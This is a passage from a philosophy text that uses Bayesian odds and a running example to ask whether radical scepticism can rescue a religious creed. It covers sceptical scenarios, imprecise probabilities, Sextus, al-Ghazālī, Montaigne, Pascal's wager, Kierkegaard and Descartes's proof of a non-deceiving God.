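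How probable would the demon have to be to bring the odds down to 2 to 1? If *s* is the scenario's prior, the odds are:

(0.9(1 − *s*) + 0.5*s*) / (0.001(1 − *s*) + 0.5*s*)

Setting this equal to 2 gives 0.9 − 0.4*s* = 0.002 + 0.998*s*, so *s* = 0.898/1.398, or about 0.64. After the evidence, the demon's probability would be about two thirds. So to bring the odds against a young Earth down to 2 to 1, its defender has to think there probably is a demon.

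Few people who raise these scenarios believe in them nearly that strongly. Eric Schwitzgebel, who thinks most people take them too lightly, puts his confidence in all radically sceptical scenarios combined at about 1% in *1% Skepticism*. If A and B were equally likely under every one of those scenarios, a person with his confidence would still favour the old Earth by about 163 to 1.

### Why doubt cannot put the loser ahead

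The scenario adds the same amount, 0.5*s*, to the top and bottom of the fraction. This brings the ratio closer to 1, but the top stays larger for any *s* below 1. At *s* = 1, when we are certain of the demon, the odds return to their starting value of 1 to 1.

If the rivals start out unequal, doubt moves the odds back towards their starting ratio. Suppose A had been four times as probable as B before anyone looked at the rocks. The evidence would raise the odds to 3,600 to 1, and a scenario that left the original odds unchanged could lower them towards 4 to 1 but never below it.

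Ruth's creed says that a man described the course of a war a century in advance. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 against that claim before she considers any evidence about the founder. Complete doubt could take her back to those odds. It also cancels the evidence that made her almost sure of the creed before she saw the letter, so she can't appeal to that earlier confidence.

She could get past this limit with a scenario that favours her side. A young-Earth believer might propose, as Gosse did, that God made a young world with the marks of age. If that hypothesis has a prior of 0.1 and gives the evidence a probability of 0.5, and A and B otherwise have priors of 0.45 each, the odds come to 0.405 against 0.05045, or about 8 to 1 for the old Earth. But the hypothesis is a version of B, not a general doubt, and adding it has raised B's total prior from 0.5 to 0.55. For even odds, it would need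 a prior of about 0.47, and its defender would have to justify starting with that much confidence in it.

An example with only two rivals also makes the sceptic's position look better than it usually is. Suppose there are ten creeds, exactly one of which is true, and they start out equally probable. If the evidence has a probability of 0.9 on one of them and 0.001 on each of the others, the favoured creed ends up at about 99% and each of the other nine at about 0.1%. Total doubt cancels the evidence and returns every creed to 10%. If Ruth's creed is one of those nine, doubt has raised its probability from about 0.1% to 10%, but the odds are still nine to one that it is false.

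### Whether sceptical theories predict the evidence

The fall in the odds from 900 to 17 depended on assuming that the evidence has a probability of 0.5 under the demon scenario. If that probability is only 0.001, the total for A is 0.405 + 0.00005 = 0.40505 and the total for B is 0.00045 + 0.00005 = 0.0005. The scenario then lowers the odds only slightly, from 900 to 1 to about 810 to 1.

Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, argues that the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis should have a very low probability. In his view, its main flaw is the feature that people often say lets it explain our experience perfectly, which is that the scientists could produce any experience at all. A hypothesis that fits every possible experience has to spread its probability over all of them, so it gives very little to the orderly kind that we actually have.

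To show how rare order is, Huemer had a computer fill a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with random colours. He generated 200 such images, and they all looked like the same static. In theory the program could produce a picture of the Eiffel Tower, but nobody would live long enough to see it. Likewise, almost every sequence of sensations that a machine could feed to a brain would be meaningless.

A sceptic may answer that the scientists would not choose at random. Huemer agrees that it is better to consider what the scientists might want and be able to do, but he thinks the result is much the same. They might want to give the brain pleasure, amuse themselves, or produce only the sensation of purple. To give it an ordinary life in the early twenty-first century, they would have to want something rather dull and have nearly perfect equipment and a gigantic program with no noticeable bugs.

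The theory that I perceive a real world doesn't predict the details of my experience either. It doesn't predict that I will see a yellow tablecloth, or even that I will be a human and not an octopus. Huemer accepts that such details are very improbable on any broad theory, so he compares the theories on broad features of experience, such as the way it seems to show us lasting objects. He also admits that a real world could be chaotic, so the real-world theory has to add that the world contains lasting objects that obey laws. But the vat theory also has to include lasting objects, since it involves a vat and a computer, and even with them it doesn't lead us to expect orderly experience.

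The sceptic can build my exact experiences into the vat story, which makes the evidence certain if the story is true. But the more detailed story is less probable from the start, because it describes only one of the many things the scientists might do. Huemer, in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, says that the added detail lowers the prior by at least the same ratio as it raises the likelihood, so it doesn't improve the story's odds against its rivals.

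In the demon example, suppose the demon has a prior of 0.1 and a one in a thousand chance of arranging the rocks just as we find them. The hypothesis of a demon who arranges them in exactly this way then has a prior of 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 and a likelihood of 1. Half of that 0.0001 goes to each rival, as before, and the odds are again about 810 to 1.

Ruth's position also becomes less probable when she adds assumptions to her creed. Suppose that, if the creed were true, there would be a one in twenty chance that a scribe had changed the place name and a one in fifty chance that the secretary had written a false letter. The creed together with both assumptions fits Thomas's evidence, but if the two events are independent, the combination has only a thousandth of the creed's original probability.

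Huemer sees a similar weakness in some appeals to God. He imagines a philosopher in 1787 who rejects Newton's theory of gravity because God might be moving the planets by will alone. This explanation would fit any motion, so the regular orbits that astronomers observed are no evidence for it. A theist can avoid the problem by saying what a good God would be likely to do. Huemer considers this reasonable, but then evidence can count against the belief as well as for it, and the existence of evil becomes a more pressing objection.

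### Where the priors come from

All of this requires some way of assigning priors. Huemer relies partly on the principle of indifference, which says we should treat possibilities as equally probable when we have no reason to favour any of them. A well-known problem is that the possibilities can sometimes be divided up in several ways. Suppose a driver covers 100 miles in between one and two hours. If all times are equally likely, the probability that she took less than an hour and a half is a half, but if all speeds between 50 and 100 miles an hour are equally likely, it is two thirds. Huemer prefers two thirds, because the speed explains the time and not the other way round. He admits he has no complete rule for such cases, but he thinks the vat hypothesis does badly on either of the natural ways of dividing up its possibilities.

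Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, is less optimistic. He considers real-world and sceptical hypotheses that are both constructed to entail all our evidence, so any difference in their probabilities must come from their priors. He then asks how far a preference for simplicity would help.

One of his arguments uses simulations inside simulations, in which a world might have any number of layers of reality. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so they must shrink as the number of layers grows, and the least arbitrary arrangement makes a single layer the most probable. He also argues that extra layers leave more details to settle. If the only detail is whether Newton's laws hold in each layer, one layer gives two possibilities and two layers give four. If each number of layers has the same total probability, every detailed one-layer story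 therefore starts out more probable than every detailed two-layer story.

Bradley concludes that the real world is slightly more probable than each particular simulation hypothesis, but less probable than all of them together. If he is right, simplicity alone does not defeat scepticism. This is about as much as Ruth could hope for from a Bayesian, but it shows only that the sceptical scenarios may deserve a high prior. If they make both sides of her dispute with Thomas false, the odds between the two sides don't change, and if they leave the dispute open, they still can't make her side the more probable one.

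Linnemann and Wuthrich (2026) note in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that people who start from different priors tend to reach the same conclusion when data are plentiful, though this often fails at the frontiers of research. More data also can't settle a disagreement over a scenario designed to match the real world in every observation, because no observation could favour one over the other.

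Schwarz, in *Evidential externalism as an antidote to skepticism?*, argues that everyone needs priors that count against some possibilities. Suppose we have seen 112 ravens, all black, and think the next one will probably be black too. Our observations fit both "112 black ravens and then another" and "112 black ravens and then one of some other colour", so we must have given the first a higher prior. Without such a preference, nobody could learn from experience. In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, Schwarz gives simulation scenarios a very low prior for a similar reason, and readily admits that this begs the question against anyone who thinks we are in one.

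A sceptic can reject the preference, but then she has no reason to expect the next raven to be any particular colour. Vassend (2023), in *What hinge epistemology and Bayesian epistemology can learn from each other*, adds that the claim that an external world of physical objects exists cannot by itself make rational inquiry possible. That fits Huemer's admission that a real world might have been chaotic. Inquiry seems to need more definite expectations about how the world behaves.

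Some recent work concerns Boltzmann brains, brains that form from the random movement of atoms and last for a moment, with false memories. On some models of the universe, they vastly outnumber ordinary observers with the same experiences, which seems to imply that each of us is probably one. Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, apply Bayes's rule in odds form. If the prior odds of being a Boltzmann brain are 1 to 100, that hypothesis becomes the more likely one only if a Boltzmann brain is more than a hundred times as likely as an ordinary observer to have our evidence. They argue that it is less likely to have it, because a randomly formed brain could have any jumble of sensations, while an ordinary observer's experiences have to be fairly coherent. They assume that we have some answer to traditional scepticism, so their argument shows only that modern physics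 does not revive the doubt.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) treats this as a problem about priors in general. It argues that without a bias towards some hypotheses, we would have to conclude that we are probably Boltzmann brains even if the universe contained none. With a suitable general-purpose prior, observers who knew their universe was full of such brains would still regard themselves as ordinary and make ordinary predictions.

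Ángel Pinillos proposes a Bayesian rule about knowledge, which says that if someone was too unsure of a claim to know it, she cannot come to know it through evidence she was certain to get even if the claim were false. According to Gonnerman and Waterman's *Navigating Skepticism*, Pinillos thinks we feel an urge to say "I don't know that I'm not a brain in a vat" because a mental shortcut meant to approximate this rule misapplies it. People were already highly confident that they had hands, which entails that they are not mere brains, so the rule does not imply that they lack knowledge. Gonnerman and Waterman reply that most people who hear about the vat appeal to how things *seem* to them, and that the argument works best for the few who would have appealed to their hands. Whoever is right, deciding whether Thomas *knows* the Earth is old would not change the 900 to 1 odds.

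### Suspending judgement is not a probability of one half

These calculations represent total doubt by giving the rivals equal probabilities. A sceptic may object that suspending judgement about the age of the Earth is different from being 50% confident that it is old.

There are good arguments for distinguishing suspended judgement from a particular level of confidence. *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts* (del Rio, 2022) describes a large lottery with one more winning ticket than losing tickets. Each ticket's chance of winning is slightly above a half, and a ticket-holder should have exactly that much confidence that she will win, yet she should surely suspend judgement about whether she will.

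Jane Friedman argues, and del Rio agrees, that suspending judgement about a claim does not mean giving it a probability of one half. If we gave that probability to each of ten unrelated claims about which we have no evidence, the probability that at least one is true would be 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9%, and the probability that all are true would be about 0.1%. But we may reasonably suspend judgement about those combined claims too. Allowing any probability between, say, 10% and 90% does not solve the problem, because a long enough list of claims will produce combined probabilities outside that range.

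The same objection applies to the ten creeds. Filomeno, in *Suspension of judgment, non-additivity, and additivity of possibilities*, imagines Indiana Jones facing ten chests, one of which contains treasure. On the view Filomeno adopts, Jones should say that he doesn't know, rather than give each chest a probability of 0.1, because he has no reason to think that whoever hid the treasure was equally likely to choose any of them. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, borrows David Albert's question, "What part of 'I don't have a clue' do you not understand?", to make a similar point about the chance that an Elizabethan play has exactly 16,633 words.

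Yet Filomeno thinks that Jones can still make comparisons. If one path leads to two of the chests and another to the other eight, he should be more confident that the treasure lies along the path to the eight. By the same reasoning, someone who knew only that one of ten creeds, including Ruth's, was true should be more confident that it was one of the other nine than that it was hers. This assumes a sensible way of counting creeds, but it does not require us to assign any of them a numerical probability.

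Some Bayesians represent ignorance by a range of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* uses the example of a forecast of global warming, where it is hard to justify a confidence of 0.75 rather than 0.75001. A range avoids that false precision. A thorough sceptic might say that her range for the claim that the Earth is old runs from 0 to 1.

*Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (Rinard, 2013) shows that this would keep her from learning from supporting evidence. Suppose an urn contains either only green marbles or exactly one green marble in ten, and we give "all green" the full range of probabilities from 0 to 1. If we draw a green marble, we update the range by applying Bayes's rule to every number in it. A starting value of 0.5 rises to about 0.91, but 0 stays at 0, 1 stays at 1, and each number in between is replaced by a smaller one that has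 risen to its value. The range is therefore still 0 to 1, and it would be the same after four billion green draws, returning the marble each time.

Leaving out 0 and 1 themselves does not help, because there are still starting values as close to them as we like. But narrower ranges do respond to evidence. If the prior for the old Earth lies anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, the invented evidence from the rocks moves the whole range above 99%. So a sceptic who wants a range that evidence cannot move has to choose one that would also keep her from learning what is in the urn. (Alan Hájek has used ranges that include zero to resist Pascal's wager, though Duncan, in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, calls this a form of dogmatism.)

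Finally, the sceptic may refuse to allow any probabilities, whether as numbers, ranges or comparisons. The calculations in this section then don't apply to her, so Thomas can't tell her that the odds are 900 to 1. But she can't say that they are 1 to 1 either, because "equally likely" is a probability judgement too. Huemer observes that being unable to say how probable something is does not make it improbable. On his view, which ties justification to probability, a person who can't assess any probabilities can't tell whether our ordinary beliefs are justified, and so has no basis for saying that they are not. Ruth would have to give up her claim that she and Thomas are equally unjustified, and if she kept the creed, she would need a reason other than that it is likely to be true.

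## Checking what brings the belief back: custom, grace, choice and the wager

Ruth can refuse to say what is likely, but on Sunday morning she still has to decide whether to go to church. Ancient critics of scepticism thought that a complete sceptic could not decide even that. People eat bread because they believe that it is food, and someone without beliefs seems to have no reason to eat the bread rather than the plate. Thorsrud (2011), in *Sextus Empiricus on Skeptical Piety*, sets out this inaction objection roughly as follows:

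1. Nobody can act intentionally, skilfully or ethically towards a thing without the relevant beliefs about it.
2. The sceptic has no beliefs about it.
3. So the sceptic cannot act towards it in any of these ways.

### Sextus on living by custom

Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Skepticism* (1996), Benson Mates's translation of the *Outlines*, answers by separating two meanings of "criterion". One is the standard of truth described earlier, and he suspends judgement about whether anybody has one. The other is a guide to action, and for that the sceptic uses appearances. Honey appears sweet to him, so he can put it on his bread while suspending judgement about whether it really is sweet. Sextus admits that "we cannot be wholly inactive" and lists four things that guide a sceptic's life:

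- nature, which enables people to perceive and think
- feelings, as when hunger drives them to food
- local laws and customs, from which they accept that piety is good and impiety bad
- training in arts and crafts.

Sextus adds that he says all this "without belief". His sceptic therefore worships as his neighbours do. *Quasi-Fideism and Sceptical Fideism* quotes a passage in which Sextus says there are gods who look after us, though Pritchard thinks he is only going along with what people around him say.

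This may look insincere. Penelhum called it "halfhearted conformism", and Sextus adds to the suspicion by saying elsewhere that a sceptic who worships in the traditional way will probably be safer than other philosophers. Thorsrud discusses a defence by Julia Annas, who argues that ordinary Greeks took part in religion because they belonged to a community, and that they readily accepted foreign gods because they had no universal theory of the divine. If so, a sceptic could share their beliefs while doubting the philosophers' theology. Thorsrud replies that ordinary Greeks did hold beliefs about how the world works. For example, sick people slept in the temple of Asklepios, the god of healing, hoping he would tell them in a dream how to get well. Thorsrud prefers to reject the premise that action requires belief. He says religious impressions and feelings can move a person to sincere worship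 even if they fall short of belief.

Neither defence helps Ruth much, because her church has a creed. Accepting one creed means rejecting others that contradict it, so Thorsrud concludes that a Pyrrhonist who claimed to belong to such a religion would be insincere. Ruth can sing the hymns out of habit or affection, but she can't sincerely declare that the founder wrote before the war while suspending judgement about when he wrote.

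Sextus also has a reply for people who have no answer to an argument. He says that a philosophical school's argument was already sound before the school's founder was born, although nobody had noticed it. In the same way, there may now be a sound argument on the other side that nobody has found, so we shouldn't assent yet. This gives Ruth an excuse for not accepting Thomas's conclusion about the letter straight away, but it also gives Thomas an excuse for not accepting any argument for the creed.

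### Two questions for a tie-breaker

Most believers want more than Sextus offers. They want a tie-breaker, something that entitles them to hold one belief and not its rivals after they have doubted everything. Any candidate faces the same two questions as the relevant differences discussed earlier:

- Does it survive the doubt that the believer has just raised?
- Could a rival use it equally well?

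Sextus can follow custom despite his doubt, because he doesn't claim that the customs rest on any truth. But a rival can appeal to custom equally well. By custom, an Athenian honours Athena and an Egyptian honours Isis. Sextus doesn't mind, since he isn't trying to show that the Athenians are right, but anyone who is trying to show that can't rely on custom.

### Al-Ghazālī's light

In *Deliverance from Error* (1980), written in the early twelfth century, the Muslim theologian al-Ghazālī recalls noticing as a young man that Christian children grew up Christian, Jewish children Jewish and Muslim children Muslim. After that he could no longer believe things just because his parents and teachers did. He says people can conform in this way only while they don't realise they are doing it. Once they do, their conformity breaks like glass, and nobody can piece it together again. If he is right,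 a believer who has seen that she holds her creed only because of her upbringing cannot go back to believing it on that basis.

Al-Ghazālī wanted knowledge that left no room for error, like the knowledge that ten is more than three. If a man denied this and turned a stick into a snake to prove his point, al-Ghazālī would wonder how he did it but wouldn't doubt the arithmetic. Only the senses and self-evident truths seemed to offer such certainty, and he soon found the senses unreliable. A shadow looks still although it is slowly moving, and a star looks as small as a coin although geometry proves it larger than the earth. In these cases reason corrects the senses. He then wondered whether some higher judge might correct reason, just as waking up corrects a dream. He couldn't rule this out, because any proof would have to start from the self-evident truths he was doubting.

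For nearly two months he was a sceptic, though he told no one. He then recovered his trust in reason without finding an argument for it, and attributed his recovery to "a light which God Most High cast into my breast".

He could not have shown a sceptic that this light survives the doubt, because dreamers feel certain too, as he had pointed out himself. An externalist might reply that if God did repair his mind, he was right to trust it whether or not he could prove it. That seems fair, but nobody else can learn from it whether God did.

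A rival could use the light, because it restored confidence in truths that Christians, Jews and atheists all accept, such as that ten is more than three. Al-Ghazālī didn't treat the light as settling which creed was true. After his recovery he studied four groups who claimed to have the truth: the theologians, the philosophers, the Batinites (who relied on the teaching of an infallible imam) and the Sufis (who sought God through mystical experience). He spent nearly three years on philosophy alone, and turned to the Sufis last. If a similar light cured Ruth of her doubt, she would still have to use her restored reason to assess the secretary's letter.

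She might instead say the light showed her that the creed is true. Other people have been just as sure of other gods. The Greek writer Aelius Aristides believed that Asklepios was treating his many illnesses. He felt better when he followed the god's prescriptions, and when other people's advice made him worse, he took this as further proof of the god's power. Thorsrud observes that no evidence could have changed his mind, and that one could defend any occult power in the same way.

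### Montaigne's loyalty to the old Church

Michel de Montaigne lived through the French wars of religion in the sixteenth century, when Catholics and Protestants were using the sceptical arguments described earlier against each other. In *Apology for Raymond Sebond*, he praises the Pyrrhonists because their doubt makes a person like blank paper, ready for God to write on. He gives a more modest reason for his own loyalty to the Catholic Church. Every good author seems right to him while he is reading, even when the authors contradict one another. So, he says, "as I am not capable of choosing, I take other men's choice", and he stays where God has placed him.

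Penelhum calls Montaigne's position "conformist fideism", which identifies faith with loyalty to a tradition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such faith as temperate, tentative and based more on action than on doctrine. It resembles Sextus's way of life, except that Montaigne professes the faith and Sextus only observes the customs.

Montaigne's scepticism undermines his idea that God has placed him in the Catholic Church, since this is a claim about what God has done. He also argues, more cautiously, that every new doctrine has replaced one that people used to accept, and may be replaced in turn. People thought the heavens moved until a few ancient Greeks, and later Copernicus, said that the earth did, and in a thousand years they may think something else. When he can't answer an argument, he assumes that someone else can. This is sensible advice for someone who changes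 his mind with every book, especially in a country where changes of religion were causing bloodshed. But every old doctrine was once new, and a pagan in ancient Rome could have used the same argument to reject Christianity. The argument also relies on the history of ideas, which a complete sceptic claims to know nothing about.

Montaigne saw that a rival could also appeal to loyalty. He wrote that different witnesses, with similar promises and threats, could have given us the opposite belief in the same way, and that "we are Christians by the same title that we are Perigordians or Germans" (Périgord was his home region). He said that every religion has hope, trust, ceremonies and martyrs. He thought virtue ought to be the special mark of Christianity, but that Christians behaved worse than Muslims and pagans.

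Scholars disagree about whether Montaigne was a fideist at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Popkin and Frédéric Brahami among those who think he was, and Ann Hartle among those who think he wasn't. Much depends on how the essay is organised. Sebond was a theologian who tried to prove the articles of Christian faith from nature, and Montaigne defends him against two objections:

- Christians should not support their faith with reason, because it comes from God's grace.
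- Sebond's arguments are too weak to prove what he wants.

Montaigne attacks reason as part of his reply to the charge that Sebond's arguments are weak. He may be turning the objectors' standards against them by showing that nobody else's arguments would meet them either. When he answers the pious objectors, he says the noblest use a Christian can make of reason is to serve faith.

In *The Dialectic of Faith and Reason in the Essays of Montaigne*, Hartle (2001) argues that Montaigne accepts neither objection. On her reading, he denies both that faith is a private inspiration nobody can explain to others and that reason is independent and can make everyone agree. He defends a harmony between examined faith and humbled reason. Other readers think he was secretly an atheist. Hartle replies that nobody can refute this, because anything Montaigne says in favour of Christianity could be part of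 the disguise. Her reading fits his reply to the pious objectors well, but it has to explain away his praise of doubt for making room for faith.

Whatever his own view, Montaigne warned against using scepticism in this way. Towards the end of the essay he addresses the unnamed woman he wrote it for, who is clearly of very high rank and whom scholars usually take to be the princess Marguerite of Valois. He tells her to go on defending Sebond with ordinary arguments, and calls his own attack on reason a "desperate thrust" and an "extreme remedy". He describes it as a fencing trick in which "you are to quit your own arms to make your adversary abandon his". He says she should use it very rarely, and only if one of the "new doctors" threatens her faith with clever arguments.

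Montaigne illustrates the danger of this defence with two examples. Gobrias, wrestling with a Persian lord, told Darius to strike even if the sword went through both of them. Some Turkish prisoners on a Portuguese ship set fire to the gunpowder and blew up their captors, the ship and themselves. Montaigne thinks it reckless "to lose yourself that you may destroy another". By his standards, Ruth has been reckless in undermining every claim, including her own, because of one letter.

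### Pascal's heart and Kierkegaard's choice

Penelhum contrasts Montaigne's kind of faith with "evangelical fideism", in which faith is passionate and certain, and doubt only prepares the way for it. Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) fits this description much better than Montaigne. After a mystical experience in 1654, he spent much of his life around the monasteries of Port-Royal, working on a defence of Christianity that he never finished.

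According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pascal thought that the usual arguments could at most prove the "god of the philosophers", not the God of Abraham, Isaac and Jacob. He also thought it unfair to complain that Christians have no proofs, because they say their God is beyond understanding and would contradict themselves if they proved his existence. This explains why there might be no proof even if Christianity is true, but followers of any other god beyond human understanding can give the same explanation.

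Pascal believed that faith comes from God's grace. In a fragment in *Of the Means of Unbelief*, on the website A Puritan's Mind, he says that proof is human but faith is "a gift of God", which God puts into the heart, often by using proof. So he isn't telling people to stop giving reasons. He also wanted people to keep looking, and in a fragment in *Of the Necessity of Wager*, on the same site, he complains about those who spend a few hours reading Scripture, question some priests and then boast that they have searched in vain.

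A feeling of conviction survives general doubt, as does the peace Ruth feels when she prays, but the claim that God put it there does not. A Calvinist could also claim that God had put a different understanding of the Church into his heart, and Pascal could not refute him by examining his own heart.

Søren Kierkegaard (1813–1855), a philosopher from Lutheran Denmark, made uncertainty a part of faith. He attributed many of his books to fictional authors, whose views may not be his own. The argument in them is roughly that historians and scientists get closer to the truth without ever reaching certainty, so a faith that depended on their work would always have to wait for the next result, and a new discovery could destroy it. And if a philosopher could prove that God exists, people could accept the conclusion as they might accept a theorem, without changing how they live. Faith therefore requires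 a "leap", a passionate commitment that a person makes while remaining objectively uncertain. Kierkegaard compares the believer to someone floating over 70,000 fathoms of water.

This choice survives doubt better than Montaigne's loyalty or Pascal's grace because it doesn't depend on evidence that a sceptic could take away. But Kierkegaard didn't need to doubt everything to make room for it. On his account, scholars can still approach the truth in their own field, which for Ruth would include the study of old letters. He asks the believer to commit herself despite uncertainty, but asking her to commit to a historical claim that the evidence makes very improbable goes further than that.

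Passion doesn't help anyone choose between creeds. A member of a rival church can leap with just as much passion, and so can an atheist who stakes his life on there being no God. Critics also object that a leap without rational assurance could just as easily end in disaster. If Ruth answers that she would leap only towards a good creed, she must have some way of telling which creeds are good.

Al-Ghazālī ended up as a Sufi, Montaigne and Pascal as Catholics, and Kierkegaard as a Lutheran. They all moved in broadly the same way from the limits of reason to something beyond it, but their creeds cannot all be true. One of them may still have been right, and God may have led him there. But someone starting with only her doubt and the advice to trust the light or take the leap could not tell which creed she should accept.

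### Pascal's wager

Pascal had another argument, which appeals to self-interest and doesn't try to show that God exists. Reason, he says, cannot settle whether there is a God. Nor can we stay neutral, because someone who doesn't choose God has in effect chosen against him. So we should look at what we stand to gain or lose:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | Infinite gain | Finite gain or loss |
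| Do not believe | Infinite loss | Finite gain |

To compare the choices, we work out the expected value of each one by multiplying the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A £10 bet with a 1 in 20 chance of paying £400 has an expected return of 0.05 × £400 = £20, so it is a good bet even though it will probably lose. If *p* is the probability that God exists and *f* is the finite value of believing if he doesn't, the expected value of believing is:

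*p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *f* = ∞

The expected value of betting on God is infinite for any probability *p* above zero that God exists, so the wager doesn't require us to think that God is likely to exist. Since choosing to believe something is difficult, Pascal advises living as a believer and trying to acquire the belief.

Someone who doubts everything can't make the wager. To make it, she has to trust her arithmetic and think that God might reward believers and is no more likely to reward unbelievers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Pascal seems to waver between saying that we know nothing about God's nature and making definite assumptions about it. If Ruth says that nobody knows anything, she has no more reason to expect a reward for believing than a punishment.

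The best-known objection, usually called the many-gods objection, is that rival believers can make the same wager. Suppose there are two creeds, A and B, and each promises infinite happiness to its followers and infinite loss to everyone else:

| | A is true | B is true | Neither is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe A | Infinite gain | Infinite loss | Finite result |
| Believe B | Infinite loss | Infinite gain | Finite result |
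| Believe neither | Infinite loss | Infinite loss | Finite result |

If we ignore the losses, the infinite reward makes the expected value of believing either creed infinite, even if A has a probability of 0.9 and B has a probability of 0.0001. The same is true of every other creed with a positive probability, including a newly invented one. If we count the losses, the expected value of believing either creed contains both an infinite gain and an infinite loss, and their sum is undefined. Either way, the wager gives Ruth no reason to choose her church over another.

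Jeff Jordan replies that the wager can still show that atheism and agnosticism are irrational, even if it can't choose between religions. The table seems to support him only because it has no column for a God who rewards people for following the evidence honestly, or for one who saves everybody. Without those columns, someone who believes neither creed can never win the infinite reward. If either God has any chance of existing, not believing also has a chance of an infinite reward. And even if Jordan is right, Thomas could avoid the irrationality by joining a different church from Ruth's.

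A second reply is to treat infinite rewards as a tie and choose the most probable creed, which in the example would be A. This seems reasonable, but it makes evidence important again. Ruth would have to compare the probability of her creed with those of its rivals, and the secretary's letter would count against hers.

Joshua Golding reaches a similar position by making the reward finite. He argues for a religious way of life, which requires a person to think only that God's existence is possible and that living religiously gives her a slightly better chance of a good relationship with God. Golding holds that no amount of other goods could equal that relationship. Since its value is finite, the path with the best chance of reaching it has the highest expected value, other things being equal. But expected values have to be on a single scale, and it is unclear how a good of a completely different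 kind fits on the same scale as money or pleasure. Even if Golding can solve this, the believer still has to judge which path is most likely to succeed.

Some critics find the wager distasteful. William James thought that faith expressed in the "language of the gaming-table" was near its end, and that if he were God he would enjoy refusing such believers their reward. Montaigne had already mocked people who turn to religion because they fear death, and who believe only "for want of courage to disbelieve". Defenders answer that Pascal meant the wager as a first step towards real faith, and that he offered it only for a question reason could not decide, so he wasn't asking anybody to believe something they had good reason to doubt. This is a fair defence of Pascal, but it doesn't apply to Ruth, who has good reason to doubt her creed unless she can answer the letter.

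### Faith as a gift

A fideist can say that these tests miss the point, because he never claimed that faith would win an argument. Pascal called faith a gift, al-Ghazālī said that people who expect truth to depend on careful proofs underestimate God's mercy, and Montaigne wrote that only God's grace can properly join the soul to him. Someone who gets an unsigned note from an old friend may correctly recognise at once who wrote it, even if she can't prove it to a stranger. Similarly, God may have given a person her faith, and what she believes may be true, even though a believer in a rival faith can say the same about his.

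I think of no test in this section that could show that the fideist is wrong about this.

 The answer has a cost, however, because a believer who gives it can no longer use her faith in the argument.

Ruth could not offer the gift to Thomas as a reason to believe the creed, or blame him for not believing it if he hasn't received the gift. She could not use it to show that a member of a rival church is mistaken when he says God has given him a different faith. She would also have to drop her claim that Thomas's position is no better supported than hers, since where her belief came from doesn't affect how good his evidence is. And she would no longer need scepticism, because God could have given her faith whether or not people know ordinary things such as when their trains leave. At most, doubt might make her humble enough to accept the gift, as Montaigne suggested.

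The letter would still matter, because the creed makes a claim about when a man wrote a text, and that claim is historical even if Ruth calls her belief a gift. If God really has told her that the founder wrote before the war, that outweighs anything the secretary wrote. But the letter is a reason to ask whether God has told her this, or whether she believes it because she grew up in her church. Montaigne feared that most Christians held their religion for human reasons of that kind. He thought faith from God would not be shaken by every new argument. That is a severe standard, and Ruth did not meet it when Thomas showed her the letter.

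## Judging the claim that belief in God escapes the doubt

Some theists go further than those who call faith a gift, and say that general doubt does not threaten belief in God the way it threatens other beliefs, because we can reasonably trust our minds only if God exists. If they are right, scepticism does not undermine every claim equally, since the theist can answer the sceptic and the atheist can't.

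### Descartes's proof that God does not deceive us

Descartes, who introduced the demon, relied on God to get rid of it. In the Second Meditation he found one belief that no demon could make false, namely that he existed, since a demon can only deceive somebody who exists. He was sure of this because he perceived it clearly and distinctly, and he wanted to adopt the general rule that whatever he perceived in this way was true. But a deceiving God might lead him astray even about what seemed clearest. In the Third Meditation he therefore tried to prove that God exists and is no deceiver, roughly as follows:

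1. I have an idea of an infinite and perfect being.
2. The cause of an idea must have at least as much reality as the idea represents.
3. I am finite and imperfect, so I did not cause this idea.
4. So an infinite and perfect being exists and caused it.
5. Deception always comes from some defect, and a perfect being has none.
6. So God does not deceive us.

Descartes then recovered most of his old beliefs. He argued that God would be to blame if we went wrong about things we perceive clearly and distinctly, so whatever we perceive that way is true. He added that we have a strong natural inclination to believe that our sensations come from physical things, and no way to discover that they don't, so God would be a deceiver if physical things didn't exist.

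Antoine Arnauld, a theologian whose objections Descartes published with the *Meditations*, suspected that Descartes's argument was circular. He pointed out that we can be sure God exists only because we perceive it clearly and distinctly. But according to Descartes, we can't be sure that such perceptions are true until we know that God exists.

Descartes replied by distinguishing what we perceive clearly now from what we remember having perceived clearly. In his view, we can't doubt a proof while we have every step in view. We can doubt it only later, when we remember just the conclusion and wonder whether something deceived us, and that is when knowing about God helps. He said an atheist can see clearly that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, but this isn't true knowledge, because the atheist can't rule out being deceived even about what seems most evident.

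This reply avoids the circle only if we may trust whatever we can't doubt at the moment. A sceptic will say that a demon who tampers with our reasoning could make a bad proof irresistible. At one point Descartes seems not to mind. He asks why we should care if somebody imagines that a belief is false in the eyes of God or an angel, when we are so firmly convinced of it that we could never have a reason to doubt it. That attitude may be sensible, but the sceptic was asking whether the belief is true. Many readers also find it easy to doubt the premise about the causes of ideas, even with the whole proof in mind.

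Thomas Hobbes attacked the premise that deception comes from a defect. Law (2015), in *The Pandora's Box Objection to Skeptical Theism*, quotes Hobbes's examples of doctors who deceive patients for their health and parents who mislead children for their own good. Law also cites Stephen Maitzen's point that a defective situation can call for deception without making the deceiver defective, as when only a lie will stop a terrorist from setting off a bomb. Descartes replied to Hobbes that it would be a contradiction for God to intend to deceive. Wielenberg (2010), in *Sceptical theism and divine lies*, calls this reply "disappointing" because Descartes merely asserts the contradiction.

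Suppose the proof works anyway. Like al-Ghazālī's light, it would help Jews, Muslims and Christians equally, and Ruth would lose her argument about dreaming.

### Whether only the Christian God makes reasoning possible

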